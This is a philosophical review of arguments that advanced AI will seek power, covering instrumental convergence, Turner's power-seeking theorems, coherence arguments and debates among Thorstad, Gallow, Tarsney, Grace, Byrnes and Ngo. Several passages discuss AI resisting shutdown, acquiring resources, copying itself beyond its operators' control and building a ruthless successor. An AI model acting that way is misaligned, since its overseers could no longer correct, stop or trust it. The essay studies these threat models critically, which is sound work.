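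Soares also gives an argument from the modest claim to the bold one, though it is thin. He says that an AI's targets will probably differ from those its developers intended, and cites humans as evidence. He also tells readers that he has argued for this even less than for the rest, which someone hiding a gap would be unlikely to do. If an AI had a target different from the one people gave it, and was good at getting around obstacles, it would have a reason to treat shutdown as an obstacle too. The weak point is the claim that it will have such a target and keep it when instructions change.

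Christiano is right that "wanting" means more in Soares's conclusion than in his definition, but the full motte-and-bailey charge fails. Soares left out most of the argument his warning needs, but he acknowledged leaving out its most important step. Kokotajlo's proposal to argue in stages is a fair way to continue, as long as nobody treats agreement about behaviorist wanting as progress towards showing that AI will resist its operators. A defender needs evidence that training gives AI systems goals that persist when their operators ask for something else to show such resistance.

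## From useful planning to large-scale acquisition of resources

Soares warned about an AI that would not let people stop it. The other strong prediction, that advanced AI would acquire resources relentlessly, comes from the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics and defenders both quote the version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, because those subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals. Later writers often group these subgoals under the term "power".

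### Three claims about power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires. Applied to power, the three claims are as follows.

1. Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. (This is Goal Realization.)
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. (This is Goal Pursuit.)
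3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically. (This is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

Goal Realization follows fairly easily from the planning premise. A system that picks actions for their consequences can usually do more with a larger budget or a faster computer. But the claim only concerns what would help, and a great many things would help. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that gaining an ability without giving anything up can never be a disadvantage, whether the ability is power or dancing the Macarena. The fact that an ability would help a superintelligent AI therefore doesn't show that the AI will pursue it.

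An argument for Goal Pursuit also needs premises about what the agent would have to give up to gain power and what else it cares about. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and although he sometimes compromises on these values, he would not abandon them for a large gain.

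An agent can also have non-moral reasons not to acquire resources. Gallow thinks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time and he might well fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Even with no scruples, it would be irrational for the AI to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk.

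Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also needs a claim about how far an agent will go to acquire resources. Most people pursue money in the sense that they want their salary every month, but few commit serious crimes for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad doubts that people hold back only because they expect to fail, since most find world domination rather unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and compare AI systems to states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor because they may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

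A defender may answer that humans hold back because they are weak, and that a superintelligence could get power much more easily. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the AI's desires. This reply seems too hasty for some drawbacks, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail at a given task, whatever it wants. But greater ability does not make an agent any less reluctant to break a rule it cares about, and that reluctance is what keeps Thorstad from robbing the bank.

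The maximizer premise made these gaps easy to overlook. An agent with one open-ended goal has no other values to weigh against the usefulness of power, so only risk and delay count against seeking it. Thorstad notes in passing that many existing arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume something like expected utility maximization. The planning premise allows an agent to have several concerns, so a defender who starts from it has to explain why none of them would stop the agent from seeking power.

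Gallow sees a motte-and-bailey in informal discussions, where people often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources and conclude that it will probably try. The phrase can mean that resources would be useful to the AI, which is easy to defend, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, which is the meaning that matters for predicting its behaviour. He is right about the ambiguity, but he names nobody who retreats from one meaning to the other. Bostrom doesn't, since he states the inference openly in a single sentence.

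### Slight and severe misalignment

Defenders often try to close the gap by claiming that developers will train and deploy AI systems with goals they did not intend. Thorstad asks what it means to call such systems "misaligned". If the word covers any goal that humans would not want an AI to have, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Systems like that will probably exist, but nothing suggests that they would disempower anyone.

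He offers two stronger meanings. An agent might see much less wrong with disempowering humans than it should, or it might value some achievable goal so highly that success would outweigh the harm of disempowering them. Agents like these could be very dangerous, so it matters whether there is evidence that developers will build them.

Some experiments show AI systems exploiting badly chosen rewards. One simulated agent, which earned reward when few dry tomatoes were visible, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Other experiments show goals going wrong in new settings. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts these results but says many depend on very simple systems, and none shows a failure nearly as severe as the argument needs.

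He adds that language models understand instructions far better. Using a scenario adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

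GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence that advanced AI would avoid such plans. It shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but not what would guide its actions during a long task. Thorstad's own argument depends on the difference between knowing that something is useful and pursuing it, and there is a similar difference between knowing that something is wrong and avoiding it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately, and says that advanced AI might lack the motivation but that people who expect this have to argue for it. That is fair, and the examples of buckets and keys are not enough of an argument.

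### A theorem about keeping options open

Thorstad thinks that theorems about power-seeking became popular because informal arguments had failed to persuade people. The most influential theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is based on a counting argument.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states and will stay there permanently. It is switched on in nine of them and off in the tenth. Nobody knows which state it likes best, so every ordering of the ten is equally likely. Each state comes top in a tenth of the orderings, so the agent prefers to stay on in 90% of them. It needs no survival instinct for this, because nine of the ten states it could like best are ones where it is on.

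Turner and colleagues made the idea much more general. Their agent moves between states step by step and collects a reward in each, and rewards count for less the later they come. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

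Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so its power is the average reward, 0.5. A state from which the agent can choose any of nine permanent states has a power of 0.9, because the highest of nine such rewards is 0.9 on average.

The theorem does not assume that particular distribution. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of shuffling rewards among states. If the futures available from state A include a relabelled copy of those available from state B, then the number of shuffles that give A more power than B is at least as large as the number that give B more power than A. A second theorem shows that moving into the region with more options tends to be the best choice, provided that the agent can't reach either region another way.

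Shutdown usually does badly in these comparisons because it leads to no other states. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They then suggest that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture and give little argument for it.

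Later work loosened the assumption that the agent acts perfectly. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026), a recent defence of a related argument, describes two examples. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect from one goal to another by changing a setting. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result is also mathematical rather than experimental. These extensions help a defender who has given up the maximizer premise, because the counting does not depend on perfect choice, though it still depends on treating the possible goals as a collection to count.

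### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering humanity. People who argue for catastrophe usually bring up shutdown avoidance to answer the objection that humans could just switch off an AI that was trying to take over. That reply therefore assumes that the AI is already trying to take over.

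Turner's definition of power doesn't show that a planning agent would acquire resources on a large scale. An agent has more power in his sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek that kind of power too. A defender could say that an AI must take control from humans to keep its options open, but Gallow argues that disempowering humans could also close off options, since it might leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if AI systems saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

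Thorstad's objection about "threat durability" uses the same counting method against the original argument. He takes the ten states and replaces shutdown with ninety harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does nothing but count sheep in slightly different ways. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. There are now 99 possible end states, 90 of them in Dreamland, so about 91% of orderings favour entering it.

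If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, but few people would rely on that. A defender will probably reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the ways of counting sheep as equivalent and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it also undermines the original argument. If ninety similar states can count as one, we can infer very little from shutdown being a single state. The 90% figure depended on how finely somebody divided up the agent's possible futures, and dividing them into just "on" and "off" would have given 50%.

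Thorstad's third objection is that shuffled rewards are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have after a shuffle don't influence what it does. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

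Turner's model contains no training, so it does not support the most natural reply, that the shuffles stand for other agents developers might have produced by accident. Whether they do depends on how training shapes an agent's values. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad similarly criticizes theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. Such theorems describe what would happen if developers used no judgement at all, but we want to know what will happen given the choices they make.

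Thorstad goes further and says that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Defenders of the AI risk argument dispute this claim about how well training works, but the objection to the theorem doesn't depend on it. If training leaves an AI's goals close to random in the ways that matter, the counting becomes relevant again, but then the prediction depends on evidence about training, and the theorem adds rather little.

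### How far random goals support the prediction

Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney both start with assumptions that favour the defenders. They assume that an AI maximizes expected utility and that we know almost nothing about what it wants.

Gallow calls his imaginary agent Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. Differences appear only when there are at least three options, and they depend on how much each option leaves to chance. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the spread in our estimate of an option's expected utility is proportional to

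√(Σ *P*(*w*)²),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability that the option leads to a particular world *w*. An option that is certain to lead to one world scores 1. An option with four equally likely results scores √(4 × (1/4)²), or 1/2. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances that Sia picks each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

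Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her current desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or resources. When someone asked him about plans for gaining power, he said that two of the biases have opposite effects. More plans begin by gaining power, because power creates more later choices, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

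Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the thesis. He models an agent that follows a branching path of choices and chance events to a final outcome. He treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes. If the agent can bring about everything from position A that it could from position B, and more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A. If A improves on B in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose A, and will also accept a small enough risk to reach it.

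An agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, but it can also do other things. This explains the value of survival without counting states, so Dreamland is not a problem for the explanation. Tarsney thinks information works in a similar way, as do money, energy and computing power, though he says the case for those three takes more idealization.

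Tarsney and Gallow disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia care about complete histories, including which action she took, so staying alive and doing nothing never has quite the same result as being destroyed. Shah's example of the twitching robot also depends on letting an agent care about its own actions. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and different choices can lead to the same one. Tarsney's model is the better guide if developers build AI that cares mainly about results, but an AI that also cares about how it behaves may be closer to Gallow's.

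Tarsney's positive results also apply to fewer choices than one might expect. Real options usually open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals will prefer. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

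An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth will prefer to rule out the fourth, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer to boost it, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which position an agent would regard as more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

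This problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive to both easily pleased and demanding agents. Tarsney expects it to tempt most expected utility maximizers unless seeking it has very large downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous, he thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

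The prediction depends heavily on how much more capable AI becomes than everyone who might oppose it. It also depends on whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

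Tarsney's result does not automatically carry over to an AI that merely plans. A maximizer compares every option on one scale, including near-absolute power if that is available. An AI travel agent could plan a trip by considering only flights, even if it were able to seize an airline's computers. Tarsney calls expected utility maximization a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it. He also says he has not argued that real AI systems would have random or nearly random goals.

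Clark openly accepts the stronger premise. In Clark's argument, humans who can revoke an AI's goal make that goal less likely to be achieved, so an AI that treats its goal as settled has a reason to make human intervention less likely. Clark replies to Gallow that this doesn't require goals to be chosen at random. The argument does assume that the AI's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom, so Clark says it doesn't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences, like the collector with the Fabergé egg.

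Clark also concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". An AI might respond to this incentive by making itself indispensable, influencing people, or simply complying. Even if the argument is unconvincing, it is not a motte-and-bailey, since Clark defends the strong premise and claims only what it supports.

### The kind of goal-directedness that markets reward

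Grace challenges the same step on economic grounds. Companies have a good reason to want goal-directed AI, because if a system can work out a strategy for the objective they give it, they don't have to pay a person to do so. But she argues that the goal-directedness they want may not be the kind that makes most goals deadly.

She thinks utility maximization does make many goals dangerous, though not goals that are easy to satisfy or limited to the near future. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that could affect its success. For example, an agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube could both succeed, because everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two agents are probably in conflict anyway.

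Grace calls a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximizer a "pseudo-agent". It may bring about an outcome in many circumstances without necessarily taking every opportunity to do so. Perfect maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent, including a human, is a pseudo-agent. The important question is how close a system comes to being a utility maximizer.

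She illustrates the spectrum with thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one might also open and close the windows. Much further along the spectrum is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees, and ends up renovating your house, buying research and building a mining empire. Most customers would want a system that does much less than this.

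At the other end, Grace imagines a "weak pseudo-agent" made from a huge number of reflexes, each of which specifies how its body moves in a particular situation. It might tidy your house very reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and it has no reflex that would lead it to improve itself.

A defender of the planning premise can reject this example because a system that can't find new routes when circumstances change does not plan in the required sense. Yudkowsky had also already argued that rulebooks become unmanageable when tasks get difficult. Her example of AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible is harder to dismiss. They make strategic plans, forecast the market and consider their comparative advantage, but they don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their developers didn't design them to behave that way. Such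 systems clearly satisfy the planning premise, and they don't acquire resources relentlessly.

Grace thinks market forces both encourage and discourage making AI more goal-directed. Greater goal-directedness saves human labour, but if maximizers tend to produce bad results whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will notice smaller versions of the problem long before any catastrophe. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects companies to settle on AI that is goal-directed enough to do much of what they want without too many side effects.

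This level would not necessarily be safe. Grace says it is likely to be higher than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customer. She also thinks that humans already resemble maximizers enough to be alarming. Her argument works best when small failures give a warning. If a system behaves well until it has a real chance of taking control, as Tarsney's analysis allows, customers will have no reason to buy something less ambitious before then. She concludes that the strength of the pressure towards maximization and the amount needed for disaster are both empirical questions, and that pointing out that some pressure exists doesn't answer either of them.

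### Imperfect agents that might still acquire resources

Some defenders reply that the prediction never required a perfect maximizer. One online exchange concerned a much-criticized example, an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of granite spheres. A defender wrote that the argument requires only that the AI be goal-directed enough to produce a great many spheres and have no special structure that makes it reward humans. The defender listed several agents that fall short of the expected utility model but to which the argument was supposed to apply.

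- It has every bias that humans have.
- It breaks the axioms in ways that are rare or unimportant.
- It tries to maximize spheres for one second in every five, and spends the other four just trying not to be turned off.
- It obeys arbitrary rules, such as never sending a command whose hash begins with 123. (A hash is a code that a computer calculates from a piece of text.)
- It pursues five goals together, only one of which is about consequences.
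- It changes its goal when cosmic rays strike it, but it never lets humans correct it.

The list is a partial answer to the motte-and-bailey charge. An agent can be inconsistent, distracted and biased, as human conquerors have been, and still take a great deal from others. This is a problem for the view that refuting the coherence arguments also refutes the prediction. But the agents on the list still have, by assumption, a goal with no upper limit, and two of them resist interference by definition. The planning premise includes neither feature.

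The part-time agent shows how much depends on those additions. As described, it spends four of every five seconds protecting itself, so none of its activities gives it a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose it instead spends those four seconds doing what its operators ask, including stopping. If it resists only while making spheres, an attempt to switch it off at a random moment fails one time in five. Three independent attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time.

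A good planner would do better than that. During its active second, it could copy itself to a computer its operators don't control, much as people lock up their savings to protect them from their own later impulses. So the prediction holds if the sphere-making phase can plan ahead and nothing in the other phase undoes its work. But an agent that sincerely follows instructions for four seconds out of five might tell its operators about the copy. Which phase would prevail depends on details that aren't in the list or the planning premise.

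The rule-bound agent is easier to assess, because the defender chose an unusually harmless rule that barely affects what the agent can achieve. About one hash in 4,096 begins with 123 in the usual notation, which has sixteen possible characters. When a command is forbidden, the agent can add a space to it, which gives it a completely different hash.

Other rules would make the prediction false of an AI that reliably followed them, however well it planned. Such an AI might refuse to use money or computers that nobody has assigned to it, or it might stop whenever an authorized person tells it to. A defender can reply that a capable planner with an open-ended goal will look for loopholes. If it is forbidden to buy computers, it might persuade a company to buy them on its behalf. This worry is serious if the rule is only an obstacle to something the AI wants more, but much less serious if the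 AI cares about what the rule is for, as Thorstad cares about not robbing people and would not be tempted by an offer to have someone else do it.

Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own conduct. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, nobody can be certain that it will seek power. But he suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is natural to think an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion. The two possibilities would then cancel out, and agents might still choose power more often than not. This reasoning applies only when we know nothing about the preferences, and a developer who trains an AI to stop on request is trying to make the aversion much more likely than the attraction.

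## Whether partial planners become maximizers

A defender of the AI risk argument can accept that a planning AI might care about rules, or might want only a little, but argue that it will not stay that way. If imperfect planners tend to become something close to expected utility maximizers, the planning premise does lead to the strong predictions, and the motte-and-bailey charge fails.

Defenders have suggested several ways a partial planner could become a maximizer. It might remove inconsistencies that leave it worse off, or its concern for outcomes might come to outweigh its other motives when it reflects on them. It might build a successor that is a maximizer. Developers and markets might also favour maximizers over other systems. But greater consistency alone would not support the strong predictions, because an agent can be perfectly consistent while wanting only a single train ticket,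 or while caring about its promises as much as about results. The change must also weaken any concern for rules and leave the agent with a goal that more resources would always help it achieve.

### Removing costly inconsistencies

Shah showed that any behaviour, even constant twitching, maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts this but thinks people infer too much from it. Coherence arguments can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible. And a creature whose behaviour can be described as coherent may still be incoherent, because coherence also depends on what the creature actually prefers.

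Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Her example with money is an assistant bot that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for less than you used to get for $5. The bot might have wanted exactly this series of transactions. But if it wants you to have both a good membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason to change.

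Grace calls this pressure a "force". The agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may beat it. She expects reform to produce a less conflicted version of the same agent. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin instead. The reformed agent will also pursue its aims more forcefully, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different priorities.

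Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He was disputing the claim that a superintelligent agent must care about something simply because it is intelligent. He thinks the coherence argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. Grace then suggested that the force pulls agents that weakly have goals towards having them strongly, that it probably doesn't act on systems with no goals at all, and that nobody knows how strong it is in between. Shah agreed. This helps defenders of the planning premise, because a planner already has goals at least weakly.

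Grace is cautious about how far the force goes. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature, by its own standards, should always want to become coherent. One commenter added that a creature might adopt a simple fix for the particular way others exploit it. For example, the assistant bot could check each new offer against earlier ones, much as Thornley's collector refuses anything worse than what she has turned down. That would save the $52 and leave the bot's other preferences unchanged.

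Another commenter doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real system to have coherent "preferences". The commenter compared expected utility to health points in a video game. More points are provably always better for a character in the game, but a doctor designing an artificial liver can't aim to maximize health points. This is a reasonable objection to treating the force as a measured quantity, but it doesn't show that inner conflicts are unreal.

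Even a strong force of this kind would leave most of the gap open. After reform, the assistant bot buys the $5 membership and has no use for a second gym. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. These preferences are coherent, so the creature faces no obvious internal pressure to change them. Similarly, an agent that always follows a rule against lying may earn less money, but it is not contradicting itself.

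### Whether greater capability brings consistency

Other writers doubt that capable AI will become consistent. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), by the pseudonymous DragonGod, defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions all maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. No animal fits this description. Mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, and which value guides them depends on the situation. DragonGod suspects that learned minds in general rely on the kinds of thinking that were associated with success in the past, and have no permanent final goals.

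DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation and asks defenders of strong coherence to explain why neither humans nor large AI models have it. A sympathetic commenter proposed a middle position, that agents resolve conflicts among the things they care about most but never become full maximizers, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their existing values oppose.

In a related argument, a writer known as 1a3orn suggests that becoming more capable competes with becoming more internally consistent, because capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, while consistency requires knowing and changing oneself. People who want to be more capable earn money, befriend powerful people and study useful subjects. Those who want consistency might take long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, or take psychedelic mushrooms. Humans and language models also learn a great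 many tangled habits long before they can reflect on them, which makes the habits hard to sort out later. 1a3orn does not regard the comparison with humans as conclusive.

One reply was that consistency mostly means not undermining your own goals, and that successful people manage this fairly well when they pursue something definite like money. Another participant wrote that "coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks". A project that lasts for years and covers many subjects will fail unless something keeps every action aimed at the same result. Whatever carries out the project must therefore behave like an agent with that goal, even if the AI model inside it is inconsistent. 1a3orn had anticipated this reply and largely accepted it, but pointed out that it is very different from the claim that the model will become more consistent.

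The difference matters because a task can also supply a stopping point. The scaffolded language model that managed a warehouse project stayed consistent for six months, and its work ended when the building was finished. This supports the planning premise well, but it isn't evidence that the model carries one goal from task to task. A company could instead tell such a system to keep increasing the company's profits. The system would then have an open-ended goal because the company had assigned it, and much would depend on whether the company could still withdraw it.

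A participant who trains models to keep secrets pointed out that a valuable AI must be able to stick to its goal when strangers try to talk it into emptying its bank account, but doesn't need to be able to hide an agenda from people who control everything it sees. Developers have a strong commercial reason to train AIs to resist that kind of persuasion, but success at it would not show that an AI could hide an agenda from them.

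None of this makes an inconsistent AI safe. Another participant objected that developers want systems that need less supervision, so they will train AI to hold at least temporary goals. An AI that holds goals well but occasionally switches them could still do great damage before it switches.

### Selection by developers and markets

Byrnes, who had earlier reviewed Soares's post on wanting, separates consistency from concern for outcomes. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes a pure consequentialist as an agent that decides only by what the world will be like after its course of action is over, mainly long after. An impure consequentialist can also care about what happens along the way, including how it acts. Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to care about outcomes to some extent, because wanting ambitious things to happen is the best way to make them happen. But he thinks it could have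 other kinds of preferences too, and he reconstructs three arguments to the contrary, two of which concern selection.

According to the external competition argument, pure consequentialists will beat AI systems that have scruples. Byrnes replies that an AI need only be consequentialist enough to stop rivals from appearing. The mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, but Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million fast, telepathic copies of him could prevent anyone from ever building another AI like it. This reply is weaker if many AI systems of similar ability compete for a long time, since even a small handicap might then matter.

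An AI that permanently prevents all competition has already acquired control on the scale that the strong predictions describe. Byrnes's reply to the competition argument therefore shows how an AI could keep its scruples and still take over. Whether people would be safe under such an AI depends on what its scruples are.

According to the training argument, training favours whatever earns the most reward, and the best way to earn reward is to pursue it by any means available. Byrnes takes this seriously. He expects future AI to learn mainly by reinforcement, from rewards that depend on what the AI visibly does. Under such rewards, an AI that is honest only when someone might check can score at least as well as one that is always honest. He thinks human compassion comes from rewards that depend partly on what a person is thinking. He hopes developers could build something similar into AI, but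 admits that nobody yet knows how.

Byrnes is less worried about how language models have learned so far. In a partly invented example, a model has one chance in 10^50 of producing a difficult proof before training, a 0.1% chance after learning from human text, and a 30% chance after later reinforcement learning. Learning from text improves the odds by a factor of 10^47, and reinforcement learning improves them by a factor of 300. If that is roughly right, reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviors the model learned from people, and human scruples come with those behaviors. He expects the scruples to matter less as developers rely more on rewarding success however it is achieved.

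Selection could produce a ruthless AI, but the likelihood depends on the mixture of training methods, which the planning premise doesn't specify. Developers also have reasons to select against ruthlessness. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, points out that they may deliberately make a model's values slow to change, because a model whose core values often shifted would be unreliable.

### When an agent reflects on its motives

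The remaining argument Byrnes discusses, which he calls the internal competition argument, is that as an impure consequentialist reflects, its preferences about outcomes squash its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain, and he has not seen a really compelling version.

He criticizes people who talk about "optimization pressure" as if it came from outside the AI. In his view, a superintelligent AI will optimize what it wants to optimize, by methods it wants to use. He also objects to picturing an AI as following every rule grudgingly while it searches for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, may put all their intelligence and creativity into being one.

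Jeremy Gillen, who had commented on a draft of the post, replied that even a sincere rule-follower looks for clever ways to achieve its other goals without breaking the rule, some of which will look like loopholes to an outsider. Greenblatt thought this was untrue of an agent with real integrity, because ideas such as "the humans remained in control" are fairly natural and an honest agent would not want to get around them. Gillen agreed that such an agent would not look for loopholes, but said nobody knows how to give an AI values like these that will last as it becomes more intelligent and has more options. They therefore disagree largely about how reliably developers can instil values, and less about whether reflection destroys values an AI already has.

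Ngo describes in more detail how reflection might do this. He uses "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that was useful.

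An AI might systematize its values in a similar way. One that valued curiosity and access to more tools could end up valuing power over the world, while one that valued obedience and human morality could end up wanting to do whatever people would want in some idealized situation. The same process can make an AI more dangerous or more helpful, depending partly on its starting values. Ngo worries about it mainly because it would be hard to predict or detect. An AI might not systematize its values until it faced a new situation, just as a politician who promised to govern well might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

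Ngo doubts that the process would produce an AI that maximizes something meaningless, such as a particular molecular shape. The AI's earlier self would find that goal alien and hesitate to change so much. Neural networks also have more capacity than human brains, so they may have less need for simple values. What counts as simple depends on the concepts a mind already uses, so "maximizing human flourishing" might not be much more complicated than "maximizing power". He also describes an opposite process, in which an AI that wants resources trains in settings where money is the only resource and ends up wanting just money. He agrees that all of this is very speculative.

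One commenter asked why a mind would rewrite its own values. An agent that loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy for their sake, but the economy would remain a means of helping them. Ngo answered that ordinary values are often too vague to settle hard cases, such as what counts as lying, and that a very capable mind will try to fix the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Other commenters replied that such a mind could follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, or add an exception to a rule, much as chess experts develop increasingly fine-grained rules. Ngo gives a good reason to expect capable agents to clarify their values. But clarifying a value can make it more detailed, and he hasn't shown that agents usually end up with fewer values.

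### Building a successor

DragonGod asked a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into an expected utility maximizer with one simple goal. Most people would presumably refuse. Another commenter answered that people who refuse the pill can still build a maximizer, and that humans are already building AI with new designs. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer, because developers can only produce sophisticated AI by training, which doesn't tend to create maximizers. The commenter thought this could change within a few years. It would be possible to put an ordinary mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal, though this would be inefficient and usually a very bad idea.

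A participant in the discussion with 1a3orn quoted an example from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. An AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question by designing Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, which includes accumulating resources and removing threats. This is a plausible reason for an inconsistent agent to build a consistent one. It works in the story because Agent-4 has no strong enough objection to creating something like Agent-5.

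Gillen argued that an agent with such objections might not pass them on to a successor. An AI that wants more humans to live has a reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that only objects to committing murder *itself* does not. He compared the second AI to someone who is disgusted by picking up insects but happily pays someone else to do it. Greenblatt found this unconvincing for values that an agent endorses, and asked what your future self is if not a successor. He expected that if developers told an honest AI to build an honest successor, it would either do so or warn them that it wouldn't.

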